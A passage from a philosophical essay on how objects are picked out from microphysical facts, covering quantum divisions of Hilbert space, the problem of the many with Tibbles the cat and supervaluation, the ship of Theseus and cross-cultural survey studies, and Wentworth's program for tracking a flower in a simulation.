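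Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica has argued that no procedure of this kind can give a unique answer. His argument starts with a division D that meets the criterion and a transformation V of Hilbert space that preserves lengths and angles and leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged (VHV⁻¹ = H). Moving D by V gives a new division D′. The Hamiltonian has exactly the same form in D′ as in D, so D′ also meets any criterion stated only in terms of the Hamiltonian. But the state ψ looks in D′ just as V⁻¹ψ looks in D. If V is the change that H produces over a century, then today's state, divided according to D′, looks like the world of a century ago. Other choices of V shift the phases of different energy components independently, and can give arrangements that need not occur at any time in our history.

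One reply is that the criterion should depend on the actual state as well as the Hamiltonian. This helps only if the criterion distinguishes the actual state from its transformed versions. A requirement that ψ meets at many different times, such as that large objects behave classically, still allows many divisions. A requirement specific enough to be met only once could select a single division, but it would need some justification besides giving one answer. A defender could also say that the world of a century ago and today's world belong to the same history, so choosing between D and D′ only requires specifying the time, which was already the role of I. That reply covers only the transformations that amount to a passage of time.

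Another solution is to treat position, or some division of the world into parts, as fundamental alongside the quantum state. This provides the P that Chalmers and Jackson assumed, from which the demon can start counting molecules.

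## A cat and its loose hairs: many candidates for one object

Suppose that particles do have definite positions, and that the demon turns from the lake to a cat called Tibbles, alone on a mat. Tibbles is shedding, and a thousand of her hairs are so loose that only the neighbouring hairs hold them in place. It is unclear whether these loose hairs are still part of her. The demon knows the position of every particle in every hair, but it is hard to see how it could say which particles make up the cat.

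The loose hairs are h₁ to h₁₀₀₀. Let c be the whole animal, including every loose hair, and let c₁ be all of c except h₁, c₂ all of c except h₂, and so on. That makes 1,001 overlapping cat-shaped things, each as good a candidate for being the cat as any other. Leaving out several hairs is no worse than leaving out one, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰¹.

Peter Unger named this the problem of the many in 1980, and Peter Geach published a similar puzzle about a cat the same year. *Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1993) introduced the shedding. Geach had argued that if someone plucked out h₁, c₁ would clearly be a cat, and since plucking a hair can't create a cat, c₁ must have been one already. Lewis replied that plucking turns c₁ from a mere part of Tibbles into the whole of her, so no new cat appears. This reply doesn't apply when hairs loosen gradually, because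 the candidates compete while every hair is still in place. The same problem arises for a rusting nail or a person shedding dead skin.

Dennett's test for real patterns helps only a little. Specifying an arbitrary selection of the loose hairs takes 1,000 bits, one for each hair, whereas "all of them" and "none of them" are short descriptions. The test therefore favours those two candidates over the rest, but it doesn't decide between them. Both descriptions also assume a line between loose hairs and firm ones, though looseness is a matter of degree. Lewis thought some things are by nature better suited than others to be what a word refers to, but he didn't think this helped with Tibbles, since no natural boundary separates one candidate from the others.

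### Seven claims about the mat

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* sets the puzzle out as a list of claims about a cloud. For Tibbles they become:

1. There is a cat on the mat.
2. There is at most one cat on the mat.
3. For each candidate collection of particles, there is an object that those particles make up.
4. Different collections make up different objects.
5. If two different objects are both cats on the mat, there are at least two cats on the mat.
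6. If one of the candidates is a cat, they all are.
7. Any cat consists of some collection of particles.

Each of these claims seems true, but they can't all be. Claims 1 and 7 imply that some collection makes up a cat. Any other candidate collection also makes up an object (by 3), which is different from the first object (by 4) and is also a cat (by 6). So by 5 there are at least two cats on the mat, which contradicts 2.

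Unger gave up claim 1. He thought that the concept of a cloud, like most of our concepts of ordinary things, has inconsistent presuppositions, so there are no clouds. By the same reasoning, there are no cats. If he is right, "that cat" may not refer to anything. Most philosophers find this conclusion so hard to believe that they treat it as a refutation of his argument.

Peter van Inwagen denies that tables and clouds exist, and speaks instead of particles arranged tablewise or cloudwise. He accepts cats because he makes an exception for living things, but someone stricter could say that the mat holds only particles arranged catwise. The puzzle remains, because a vast number of collections of particles on the mat are arranged catwise. Jones (2010), in *Too Many Cats*, argues that the problem concerns how many times a kind such as *cat* has an instance, so even people who deny that composite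 objects exist face it.

Others give up claim 2 and accept that there are many cats, a view J. Robert G. Williams has defended. This view is less strange than it sounds, because we often ignore most of what exists when we count. Someone who says "there's no beer" usually means there is none in the fridge.

On Ned Markosian's view, claim 3 is false. He holds that some collections of particles make up an object and others don't, and that there is no further explanation of which do. One collection on the mat could then be the cat, while the rest make up nothing. Horgan objects that a good theory shouldn't contain many specific facts that follow from no general principle. Such facts would also be a problem for the demon, which couldn't work them out from the particles and would need an extra premise for every cat.

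Another approach is to distinguish the cat from her matter. E. J. Lowe and Mark Johnston say that the candidates are lumps of tissue that constitute Tibbles, but that none of them *is* Tibbles. Lewis replied that the lumps purr and move like a cat and weigh as much as one, so counting Tibbles separately gives us 1,002 cats instead of 1,001. Lowe answered that being a cat may depend partly on a thing's history, in which case a lump could be very like a cat without being one. Jones gives up claim 4 and says that several portions of matter can constitute one cat at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to two groups of people surrounding the same building.

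Van Inwagen lets parthood come in degrees for the animals he does accept, so a loose hair might be part of Tibbles to degree 0.7. Hud Hudson points out that this multiplies the candidates, because there now seems to be a possible cat for every way of giving each loose hair a degree between 0 and 1. Van Inwagen has to say that only one of these cats exists.

Geach and Lewis both looked for a way to accept all the candidates as cats and still count one. Geach said that c and c₁ are the same cat but different lumps of tissue. Since c includes h₁ and c₁ doesn't, he had to deny that the same cat must have the same properties. Lewis relied on overlap instead. Two things can be identical, share no parts, or fall anywhere in between, and any two of the candidates share nearly all their parts. He suggested that in everyday talk, "there is one cat on the mat" can mean that there is a cat there and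 every cat there is almost identical to it. Similarly, someone crossing two roads where they have merged can say that there is only one road to cross.

The remaining option is to deny claim 6. Epistemicists say that our use of "cat" fixes a sharp boundary, so that exactly one candidate is the cat, but that nobody can know which. The facts about particles and speakers would then determine a single precise referent for "Tibbles", but we could never derive it from those facts. It is hard to believe, though, that the habits of people who have never thought about h₁₇ settle whether it is part of Tibbles.

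### Supervaluation with two loose hairs

Lewis's other answer also denies claim 6, but it doesn't rely on a hidden boundary. He thought we had never decided which precise object "Tibbles" names and would have been foolish to try. This indecision often doesn't matter. For example, if an architect designed both Fred's house and the attached garage, "she designed Fred's house" is true whether or not "house" covers the garage.

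Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluations makes this idea exact. A precisification is one way of settling every undecided choice about the words of a language. A sentence is super-true if it is true on every admissible precisification, super-false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

Suppose Tibbles has only two loose hairs, h₁ and h₂, and let b be everything that is definitely part of her. The four candidates are b, b+h₁, b+h₂ and b+h₁+h₂. Each admissible precisification puts exactly one of them in the extension of "cat" and makes that candidate the referent of "Tibbles".

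| Sentence | b | b+h₁ | b+h₂ | b+h₁+h₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one cat on the mat | true | true | true | true | super-true |
| Tibbles is a cat | true | true | true | true | super-true |
| Tibbles includes h₁ | false | true | false | true | indeterminate |
| b+h₁ is a cat | false | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| All four candidates are cats | false | false | false | false | super-false |

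With a thousand loose hairs the table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ columns instead of four, but the results in the last column stay the same. There is exactly one cat on the mat, although no candidate is determinately the cat. Writing D for "it is determinate that", the difference is one of order:

D ∃x (x is a cat on the mat) is true, but ∃x D (x is a cat on the mat) is false.

Lewis accepts that this is peculiar, but compares it to owing someone a horse when there is no particular horse that you owe them.

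Claim 6 is super-false, because on every precisification one candidate is a cat and the others aren't. This also answers Unger's argument that if exactly one candidate were a cat, something would have to select it, and nothing does. McGee and McLaughlin agree that nothing selects it, and that it is therefore indeterminate which candidate "cat" applies to, but they deny that this makes the number of cats indeterminate.

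The result depends on which precisifications are admissible. One that put two of the candidates in the extension of "cat" would give two cats, so the method has to exclude it. The usual justification is that, as we use the word, things that overlap massively don't count as separate cats. The demon would therefore need facts about speakers, as well as facts about the particles on the mat, to work out the number of cats.

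"Tibbles" and "cat" also have to vary together. If a precisification could assign each word a candidate separately, the two-hair case would have sixteen combinations, and "Tibbles is a cat" would be false in twelve of them. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, explains the link with Lewis's idea that a word refers to the most natural of the things that fit its use. On his account, vagueness arises when several things tie for most natural, and a precisification breaks the tie by ranking one above the rest. The same ranking applies to the whole language, so the candidate ranked highest for "Tibbles" is also ranked highest for "cat".

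Lewis discusses an objection that he credits to Saul Kripke. We stated the problem by saying that all the candidates have an equal claim to be the cat. But on every precisification one candidate is the cat, so this statement is super-false (false on every precisification). Lewis replies that the rule of treating super-false statements as false is only a presumption, and that we suspend it when it would make nonsense of what someone is saying. Jones argues that Lewis's approach stops us from expressing the puzzle but doesn't solve it.

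Another objection is that if every name is indeterminate between candidates, nobody has ever referred to exactly one thing, and it is unclear how we could have learned what reference is. Lewis answers that we could have learned it from imaginary examples. Names could have exact referents in a world with sharper boundaries, where hairs came off all at once, and as children we probably assumed that we lived in such a world.

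### Coins and clear cases

In *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, McKinnon (2002) argues that supervaluation doesn't solve the problem. He considers an exhibition of coins, where a precisification has to assign one candidate to each coin. If every precisification must follow some principle, such as always taking the heaviest candidate, there are too few to account for all the vagueness we find. If precisifications can be arbitrary, a coin may differ from something that isn't a coin only by a few stray atoms. But it seems to be part of the meaning of "coin" that any coin differs in some principled way from anything that isn't one. McKinnon thinks his arguments also count against epistemicism.

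Weatherson replies that a Boston subway token looks more like an American penny than a seven-sided British 20p piece does, even though the token isn't a coin. So if a principled difference has to lie in the object itself, ordinary coins and tokens already break McKinnon's rule. If the maker's intentions also count, then on each precisification exactly one candidate is the thing the mint meant to make as a coin, and the choice is principled.

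That second reply doesn't carry over to Tibbles, because cats aren't minted. But Weatherson thinks the rule is false for natural things anyway. Suppose it is unclear whether two peaks are one mountain or two. However we settle it, we will exclude something that has much the same claim to be a mountain as what we count. In Tibbles's case, the other candidates may fail to be cats only because they overlap a cat too much. The others fail in this way whichever candidate we choose, so, as a supervaluationist would expect, the test doesn't tell us which to choose.

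López de Sa (2013), in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, also thinks that vagueness comes from undecided meanings, but he argues that Lewis should have kept only the almost-identity answer. An admissible precisification must count clear cases of cats as cats, and Tibbles is as clear a case as there could be. Yet if each precisification allows only one cat on the mat, nothing there is determinately a cat. López de Sa imagines a series that runs from Tibbles to a robot pet, with one organ replaced at each step. Something halfway along counts as a cat on some precisifications and not on others, but if only one cat is allowed, the same is true of every candidate at Tibbles's end.

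A supervaluationist can answer that "there is a cat here" is super-true of Tibbles's mat and indeterminate for the halfway case. López de Sa doubts that this captures the difference. It does seem to capture a difference between sentences about the two places, though not between the candidates. Williams has a related worry. A standard explanation of why arguments from tiny changes are tempting is that people confuse "definitely, there is a cat" with "there is a definite cat". If they do, they should be inclined to deny that there is definitely a cat on the mat, and they aren't. Jones responds by giving up that explanation.

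Lewis wanted to combine his two answers. In ordinary conversation, "cat" applies to one candidate and supervaluation gives the right count. When we attend to the candidates, the word comes to apply to all of them, but almost-identity still provides a sense in which there is one cat. López de Sa observes that supervaluation then stops applying just when we discuss the problem it was meant to solve.

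One of Lewis's two reasons for thinking that almost-identity couldn't fully solve the problem was the case of Fred's garage. The house with the garage and the house without it overlap a great deal but aren't almost identical, so Fred seems to have two houses. López de Sa replies that we often refuse to count overlapping things separately, even when they are far from identical. Asked how many triangles there are in a square with both diagonals drawn, people can properly say four, ignoring the four larger triangles that each consist of two small ones. But we do sometimes count overlapping things separately. For example, someone can have three ways to get to work that all begin with the same driveway.

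Lewis's other reason was that "the cat on the mat includes h₁₇" should be neither true nor false, and supervaluation seemed the only way to get that result. López de Sa agrees that names and descriptions need supervaluation, but says that this is a separate matter from how many cats there are. His view has the awkward consequence that "Tibbles is the cat on the mat" is indeterminate. On both views, nothing makes "Tibbles" the name of one candidate in particular, whether "cat" applies to one candidate or to all of them.

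### Counting thinkers

Brains have uncertain edges too. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger says that where he seems to have one brain there may be billions, largely overlapping, each equally suited to support a thinking and choosing person. Billions of people in one chair are harder to accept than billions of overlapping chairs, which are odd but harmless. Hudson says that if someone we would call Charlie raises her arm, millions of others raise theirs, and it is unclear how more than one of them could be acting freely.

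Unger took the problem as a reason to think that people are immaterial souls. Cutter (2024) uses it to argue against physicalism in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*. *Materialism and Mental Manyism* points out that materialism leads to many minds only if no other solution to the general problem works for minds.

Supervaluation gives the expected count of one. Weatherson's example is "David Chalmers is conscious", which is super-true because, on every way of making the words precise, "conscious" applies to the candidate the name picks out and to none of its rivals. But this means that which candidate counts as conscious depends on an undecided question about words, and whether something is in pain doesn't seem to depend on that. Jones also argues that Lewis's solution can't be extended to things that refer to themselves, as people do when they say "I".

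Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, notes that philosophers widely dismiss overlapping consciousness as counterintuitive but have seldom argued against it. The number of conscious candidates could matter in practice, because Jonathan Simon appeals to the principle that, other things being equal, we should relieve the pain of more sufferers rather than fewer. If every candidate suffers, a patient with more loose particles at the edges of her brain would contain more sufferers, and so would have a stronger claim to the last dose of painkiller. But if we count sufferers by almost-identity, as Lewis counted cats, each patient counts as one sufferer.

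## The ship of Theseus: an object whose parts are all replaced

The difficulty with Tibbles was that too many candidates for being the cat occupied the same place at a single moment. After a ship has been under repair for years, there can be two candidates for being the original ship, in different places and impossible to confuse.

Plutarch writes in *Life of Theseus* 23 that the Athenians preserved the thirty-oared galley in which Theseus had sailed home until the time of Demetrius Phalereus, who governed Athens from 317 to 307 BC. They replaced its old timbers with sound ones. Philosophers used the ship as an example when they argued about growth, and they disagreed about whether it was still the same vessel.

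Hobbes made the case much harder in his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655). He imagined a man who kept the old planks and later put them back together in the same order. The man would then have a ship made of the original planks, while the repaired ship was still in the harbour.

### Two ships and one original

A three-plank ship is enough to show the problem. Workers replace planks p₁, p₂ and p₃ with q₁, q₂ and q₃, one a year, and someone stores the old planks in a shed.

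| Year | At the quay | In the shed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p₁ p₂ p₃ | nothing |
| 1 | q₁ p₂ p₃ | p₁ |
| 2 | q₁ q₂ p₃ | p₁ and p₂, loose |
| 3 | q₁ q₂ q₃ | p₁, p₂ and p₃, loose |
| 4 | q₁ q₂ q₃ | p₁ p₂ p₃, joined as before |

Let O be the ship at the quay in year 0, R the repaired ship at the quay in year 4, and A the ship that someone has assembled in the shed by then. *The Puzzles of Coincidence* gives the usual argument for each of the two. A ship survives the replacement of one plank, so the ship of year 0 is the ship of year 1, which is the ship of year 2, and so on until we reach R. But people can also take a ship apart, carry it overland and put it together again, and this seems to be what happened to A. Accepting both arguments leads to a contradiction:

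1. O = R.
2. O = A.
3. So R = A.
4. In year 4, R is at the quay and A is not.
5. So R ≠ A.

Line 5 follows from line 4 by Leibniz's Law, which says that if x and y are the same thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y:

∀x ∀y [x = y → ∀F (Fx → Fy)].

Line 3 relies on the transitivity of identity, which also follows from Leibniz's Law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) explains. Suppose a = b and b = c, but a ≠ c. Then b has the property of being identical with c and a lacks it, although a and b are one thing. So anyone who wants to keep both 1 and 2 must give up or restrict a basic principle of logic, and most philosophers would rather give up 1 or 2.

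Two people who watched the yard for all four years could agree on the table and on where every plank was at every moment, and still disagree about which ship is O. A complete microphysical description would add the position of every atom in every plank, but it would not include which ship is O.

In *The Ship of Theseus*, an extract from his book *Person and Object*, Chisholm makes the new planks aluminium and adds a captain who has vowed to go down with his ship. The aluminium ship and the reassembled wooden one collide and begin to sink, and the captain needs to know which one is his to keep his vow.

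### Keeping the same parts

Roderick Chisholm thought that a thing can't change its parts. *Mereological Essentialism*, a discussion of his view, states the principle that if x has y as a part, then y is a part of x in every possible world in which x exists. According to Chisholm, this implies that if y is ever a part of x, it is a part of x for as long as x exists.

On this view, line 1 of the derivation is false after the first repair. The thing at the quay in year 0 had p₁ as a part and the thing there in year 1 did not, so they are different things. Chisholm allowed that they are the same ship in a "loose and popular" sense. In that sense, a ship is a succession of collections of planks, each of which stands in for the ship for a while. He regarded the succession as a logical construction, not a real object.

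Whether A is the original depends on what happened while the planks were lying loose. If the scattered planks still made up one thing, then the thing from year 0 has existed all along, and in year 1 it was partly at the quay and partly in the shed. If that thing ceased to exist when the workers separated the planks, then A is the original only if it could start existing again in year 4. Chisholm's views on this changed over the years. White had argued that an individual can't come back into existence after ceasing to exist, and Hobbes offered the ship as a counterexample (Adriaenssen 2021, *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*).

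Chisholm's principle would suit the demon, which can check whether two collections have the same planks without knowing anything about ships. But almost nothing we talk about lasts long by this standard. Hobbes pointed out that if sameness of matter were the test, the man who sins and the man whom the court later punishes would be different men. By "the ship" we nearly always mean the loose succession, and we can't tell from the positions of the planks which successions count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Chisholm has to appeal to ordinary kinds, such as *ship*, to pick them out, and that it is hard to see why successions that match none of our concepts should be any worse.

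### What kind of thing it is

Hobbes thought that we can't ask whether something is the same until we know "by what name anything is called". For him, Socrates in old age is the same man as he was in infancy but not the same body, and a river is the same if it flows from the same source, whatever water is in it. Hobbes took "ship" to stand for matter with a certain shape, so he concluded that once every plank has been replaced, the repaired ship is numerically different from the original. Halfway through the repairs, on his view, it is partly the same and partly not.

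In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, Wiggins holds that identity is absolute, determinate and all-or-nothing. But he also holds that an earlier thing and a later thing can be identical only if they are the same *something*, such as the same horse or the same ship. The concept of the kind supplies a standard for when an earlier member is the same as a later one. It has to be a concept that a thing falls under for as long as it exists. *Child* doesn't qualify, because people stop being children without ceasing to exist.

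Suppose a ship lasts as long as it keeps its form and its ability to sail through ordinary maintenance. Then O is R, because there is a working ship at the quay every year, whereas in year 3 the shed contains only loose timber. This rejects line 2. The supposition is the weak point, because we also dismantle and rebuild ships. If the concept of a ship covers both practices without ranking them, it doesn't determine which ship is O when they conflict.

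Geach's answer to the puzzle about the cat would let us keep both practices. R is the same *ship* as O, and A is the same *collection of planks* as O, but transitivity holds only within a kind, so it doesn't follow that R and A are the same ship or the same collection of planks. This doesn't help when an amoeba splits in two, because the two new amoebas have an equal claim to be the same *amoeba* as the old one.

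### The statue and its clay

A sculptor shapes a lump of clay into a statue on Monday and squashes it on Friday. On Saturday the lump still exists but the statue doesn't. By Leibniz's Law, they were never the same thing, even on Wednesday, when they shared every atom. Many philosophers accept this and say that the clay only *constitutes* the statue, as Lowe and Johnston said of Tibbles and her tissue. Unlike identity, constitution isn't symmetric, since the statue doesn't constitute the clay.

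The same distinction applies to O and its planks. The old planks constituted O in year 0, a mixture of old and new constituted it in years 1 and 2, and the new ones have constituted it since. A consists of the planks that once constituted O, but A isn't O. The distinction also explains why line 2 was tempting, since it is easy to confuse where the planks are with where the ship is. But someone could accept the distinction and still hold that O went with the old planks and lay in pieces for a time. To rule that out, a defender of constitution needs a standard for the survival of ships, which the kind concept was supposed to provide.

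It is also unclear why the clay can survive squashing when the statue can't, since both have the same atoms in the same arrangement. Catherine Sutton answers that they are related differently to human intentions. If so, the demon has to examine the sculptor as well as the statue to work out what would destroy the statue. Another problem is that if someone throws the statue through a window, two things, the statue and the clay, seem to have broken the glass.

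Justin Mooney avoids counting the statue and the clay as two objects by treating *statue* as a concept like *teenager*. On his view, nothing new comes into existence when clay acquires the shape of a statue, just as nothing new does when a child turns thirteen. Daniel Korman objects that if a sculptor flattens a clay lion and then makes an elephant from the same clay, Mooney must say that the lion statue *is* the elephant statue. Mooney accepts this, and compares it to saying that a student who is now a lifeguard used to be a fast-food worker. In the ship case, he counts A as only a replica.

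If two things can occupy one place, it is hard to see why there should be only two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a congregation that sells its church to an artist, who uses it as a studio. A later owner removes the steeple and the stained glass. The place of worship ended with the first sale, the church ended with the later renovation, and the building is still there. It would be odd if the only things in a place were those we happened to have concepts for. Some philosophers therefore accept that for every possible way of surviving change, there is an object that survives in that way. On this view, the quay in year 0 would contain one thing that survives repairs, another that goes wherever the planks go, and another that ends when the first plank is removed. All of them would be real, and the remaining question would be which one "the ship" refers to.

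### Two histories that share a beginning

David Lewis and Theodore Sider reach a similar position in a different way. They hold four-dimensionalism, the view that objects extend through time much as they extend through space. As *Perdurantism, Universalism, and Quantifiers* (Varzi 2003) defines it, a thing persists by having different parts that exist at different times, just as a road reaches two towns by having a part in each.

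Many four-dimensionalists add that any collection of these parts makes up an object. On this view, the yard contains a Y-shaped object whose stem is the ship before the repairs and whose branches end at the quay and in the shed. Its parts include two histories. The repair history consists of everything at the quay from year 0 to year 4. The plank history consists of p₁, p₂ and p₃ over the same period, wherever they were. The two histories share the stage at the quay in year 0 and then gradually separate.

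The derivation fails because no single referent for "O" makes both line 1 and line 2 true. If "O" names the repair history, only line 1 is true, and if it names the plank history, only line 2 is, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Lewis held more generally that identity is never the problem in such puzzles, because everything is identical to itself and to nothing else.

So for a four-dimensionalist, the dispute about O is about reference. If the use of the name doesn't favour one history, "the original ship is at the quay" is indeterminate under supervaluation, as "Tibbles includes h₁" was. Dennett's test for real patterns doesn't obviously help, since "the vessel they sail" and "these three planks" are both short descriptions of something that continues for years. A program that tracked O through the yard would follow whichever history its programmer wrote a rule for.

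One awkward consequence is that there were already two ships at the quay in year 0, before anyone had removed a plank. Sider and Katherine Hawley avoid this by saying that "the ship" refers only to the present stage, so there is just one ship in year 0. Saying that it will be in the shed in year 4 means that a stage in the shed will be related to it in the right way. The ship will be at the quay if the right relation is continuity through repair, but in the shed if the right relation is having the same planks. The choice between these relations is still unsettled, but it now concerns what we mean by "will be" or "the same ship".

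Four-dimensionalism also gives a simple account of the statue that the sculptor squashes on Friday. The clay is a long series of stages, and the statue is the part of that series that runs from Monday to Friday. If the clay and the statue had begun and ended together, they would have shared every stage. Lewis and Sider say that they would then be a single object, and that our judgements about what it could have survived depend on whether we compare it with other statues or other lumps.

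Frank Jackson's work inspired an objection to four-dimensionalism as a whole. No momentary stage is identical to an earlier one, so the view seems to imply that new matter constantly replaces the matter of the universe. It seems that physicists should find out by observation whether this happens, and a theory of persistence shouldn't settle it in advance. A four-dimensionalist could reply that having new stages isn't the same as having new matter in the physicist's sense, but this reply relies on the theory's own account of what it is for matter to persist.

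### Surveys about a rowboat

Philosophers have disagreed even about whether the ship is a real puzzle. Smart wrote in the 1970s that the puzzle had an "obvious solution", namely that the repaired ship is the original. Scaltsas replied in 1980 that the conditions for sameness in artefacts conflict so rarely that we have no settled ranking of them. In the same year, Wiggins called the case "irreclaimably paradoxical".

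In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary readers find the case puzzling. In their story, John built a rowboat thirty years ago and named it Drifter. He has since replaced every plank and kept the old ones in his shed. Last month he reassembled the old planks using his old plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to his friends Suzy and Andy for an outing, but Suzy thinks Drifter is the repaired boat and Andy thinks it is the one made of the old planks. Participants had to side with one of them and say how certain they were, from 0 to 100 per cent.

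Rose and colleagues surveyed 2,722 people, which they describe as nearly 3,000, in 22 countries (counting Hong Kong separately). They excluded 296 who wrongly answered a question about whether the boat John had just built was made of new planks or old ones, and analysed the answers of the remaining 2,426.

Of these, 64 per cent sided with Suzy. In Italy 82 per cent did, and in Mongolia the answers split evenly. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, 71 per cent chose the old planks, as did 63 per cent of the Bedouin participants in Israel. Elsewhere, typically 60 to 70 per cent chose the repaired boat. Participants were on average about 79 per cent certain, whichever boat they chose. People who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more divided. Of those with the lowest score, 76 per cent chose the repaired boat, compared with 58 per cent of those with the highest.

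Rose and colleagues infer that the concept of persistence includes two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, which people weigh differently. They also suggest that people in traditional societies tend to judge by matter, while people in industrialised societies tend to judge by form. This is rather speculative, because it relies on 56 Nasa and 38 Bedouin participants, and the Bedouin result could easily be due to chance. The evidence for two criteria is better, since almost everywhere a substantial minority chose the other boat and was just as confident as the majority.

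Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues reply in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* that none of this shows that anyone was puzzled. In a real puzzle, such as whether "this sentence is false" is true, each person feels drawn to both answers. The survey showed only that different people gave different answers. Some people think that the novelist who writes as Elena Ferrante is the historian Marcella Marmo, and others think she is the writer Domenico Starnone, but nobody concludes that there is a problem about the transitivity of identity. Machery and others had earlier found that people disagree about whom "Gödel" refers to in Kripke's story of the stolen proof, but they did not call that disagreement a puzzle.

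Campdelacreu and colleagues suggest presenting the story in steps. Participants would first consider a wall whose bricks are replaced one by one, then a watch that is taken apart for cleaning and put back together, and finally the ship. Anyone who accepted both earlier cases would see why the ship is difficult.

In *Two Ships of Theseus*, Dranseika instead changed the available answers, letting participants choose "both" or "neither". He ran five online studies, each with 97 to 135 English speakers from the United States and Britain. "Both" was the most common answer in every study, chosen by 44 to 71 per cent of participants, while at most 7 per cent chose "neither". One participant compared the repaired boat to a rock group that has lost all its original members and is now just a covers band.

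This is much better evidence of conflict within a person, but its strength depends on how the "both" option was worded. In two of the studies, participants who chose it agreed that there is *a sense* in which each boat is Drifter. Someone can agree with that without feeling any conflict, and may just think that "Drifter" can mean two things, which is close to what a four-dimensionalist would say. In another study, participants who chose "both" reported feeling *inclined to say* of each boat that it was Drifter, which is closer to feeling conflicted. In that study, 44 per cent chose "both" and 34 per cent chose only the repaired boat, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the participants' written explanations suggested that Drifter was a single boat in two places.

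Dranseika also asked all participants which boat was the better candidate if they had to choose. With the original story, 66 per cent chose the repaired boat. When he changed the story so that the friends wanted Drifter for an exhibition at a maritime museum instead of an outing, 50 per cent did. He took the idea from Wiggins, who had remarked that someone looking for an archaeological relic and someone looking for a working vessel might find different entities in the same place. In a study with a shorter story about a ship named Theseus, 68 per cent chose the ship made of old parts. Dranseika found no sign that people generally rank one criterion above the other.

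### What the answers are evidence for

Rose and colleagues say they aren't addressing how objects actually persist. Whether their results bear on that depends on which account of persistence is right. If both histories exist and we only need to know which one "Drifter" names, it makes sense to ask speakers, because what a name refers to depends at least partly on how people use it. An even split may then show that their use doesn't determine which history the name refers to. But if Chisholm is right, the 64 per cent were describing sameness only in the loose and popular sense, and a boat can't strictly survive the loss of a plank, whatever most people say. On a view like Wiggins's, surveys could help show what our concept of a boat requires, though people can misapply a concept they share.

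The survey results also don't show which of these accounts is right, because a philosopher who thinks that the planks constitute the boat and a four-dimensionalist could both have predicted that most people would side with Suzy. Respondents' certainty doesn't help, since it was equally high on both sides, and if there is one right answer, hundreds of people were confidently wrong.

The demon could in principle have predicted all these answers, including how they change when the friends are going to a museum. But to work out what "Drifter" refers to from these facts, it would still need a principle about whose use of the name counts, and for what purpose. The name belongs to John's boat, so perhaps his intentions matter more than those of strangers reading about him.

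That may be the best approach for Chisholm's captain too. If by "my ship" he meant the vessel under his command, he should be on the aluminium one. But he may never have imagined there could be two ships, in which case what he meant when he took the vow may not determine which one he should go down with.

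## A flower in a molecular simulation: writing a program that tracks an object

Respondents in the rowboat surveys knew which boat John named Drifter thirty years ago, but disagreed about which later boat was the same one. Wentworth (2020), in *Pointing to a Flower*, turns this sort of question into a programming problem. He imagines a molecular simulation of a garden in which a user draws a boundary round one flower in the starting state, and a program must then track that flower without help. At any later moment, the program should be able to list the particles in the flower, put a box round it, or produce a picture of it with the background removed.

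Like the demon, the program has the whole microphysical description. The user has also specified what "this flower" refers to at one moment, which is information the demon lacked. The program must then determine what those words refer to a week later. By then the flower may have replaced most of its molecules, moved, opened or wilted, perhaps next to flowers that look just like it. Wentworth allows the program to return an error once the flower has rotted away, but until then its answers should roughly match a person's.

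### Six definitions that fail

Wentworth considers six simple definitions and gives at least one counterexample to each.

- The flower is the set of molecules inside the boundary at the start. But most of a flower's molecules turn over regularly.
- The flower is whatever occupies the region inside the original boundary. But the flower might move out of it.
- The flower is whatever looks like the original contents of the boundary. But a flower looks different after it blooms or wilts, and another flower may look the same.
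- The flower is an instance of a recurring pattern, which the program finds by grouping similar things together. But there may be no other flowers in the garden, and people can recognise an object unlike anything they have seen before.
- The flower is a region of high density that stays connected, through space and time, with the original region. But someone could dunk the flower in a bucket of water, which is about as dense as a petal.
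- The flower is the contents of all cell membranes that enclose DNA like that in the original boundary, plus anything within a few microns of them. But biologists can swell a specimen to see its details better, a technique called expansion microscopy, and it is still the same flower if the cells burst in the process.

The definition by molecules is Chisholm's strict standard of sameness. The DNA definition works better for ordinary flowers, but only because its author already knew some biology. It fails for plants that are clones of one another, and it doesn't apply to ships.

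One commenter on the post thought that image-recognition networks had nearly solved the problem. Wentworth replied that a network trained to recognise flowers can tell two flowers apart only by how they look.

### Information that stays inside

Wentworth's own proposal divides the variables of the simulation into three sets. X contains everything inside a proposed boundary, Y contains everything far away, and Z contains what lies in between, such as the air around the petals. The flower affects distant things only through Z, which is noisy. Its shape and colour still affect a bee on the other side of the garden, but the random motion of the air molecules erases nearly all information about the position of any particular cell.

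So there is a summary of X, written f(X), that contains everything X can tell us about Y:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who already knows f(X) can't predict Y any better by learning the rest of X. For a flower, f(X) is roughly what we could find out without using a microscope or cutting it open.

The boundary has to extend through time as well as space, because X includes the inside of the boundary at every moment. The user's line fixes only where the boundary starts. To see why the boundary should then follow the flower, suppose that the layout of the veins takes 1,000 bits to describe and the outer shape takes 50. At noon the flower is in one bed, and by one o'clock a gardener has moved the flower and its pot to another.

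| Boundary | Inside at noon | Inside at one o'clock | Size of f(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the flower | the flower | the flower | 50 bits |
| Follows only half of it | the flower | half the flower | 550 bits |
| Stays in the first bed | the flower | air | 1,050 bits |

All three summaries include the flower's shape, which affects air currents, raindrops and the eyes of anyone looking. If the boundary follows the flower, the veins stay inside it and nothing far away depends on their layout. If the boundary stays in the first bed, the flower counts as far away at one o'clock. Its veins still have their noon layout, so the variables inside the boundary at noon carry 1,000 bits of information about something outside it at one o'clock. The summary must include those bits.

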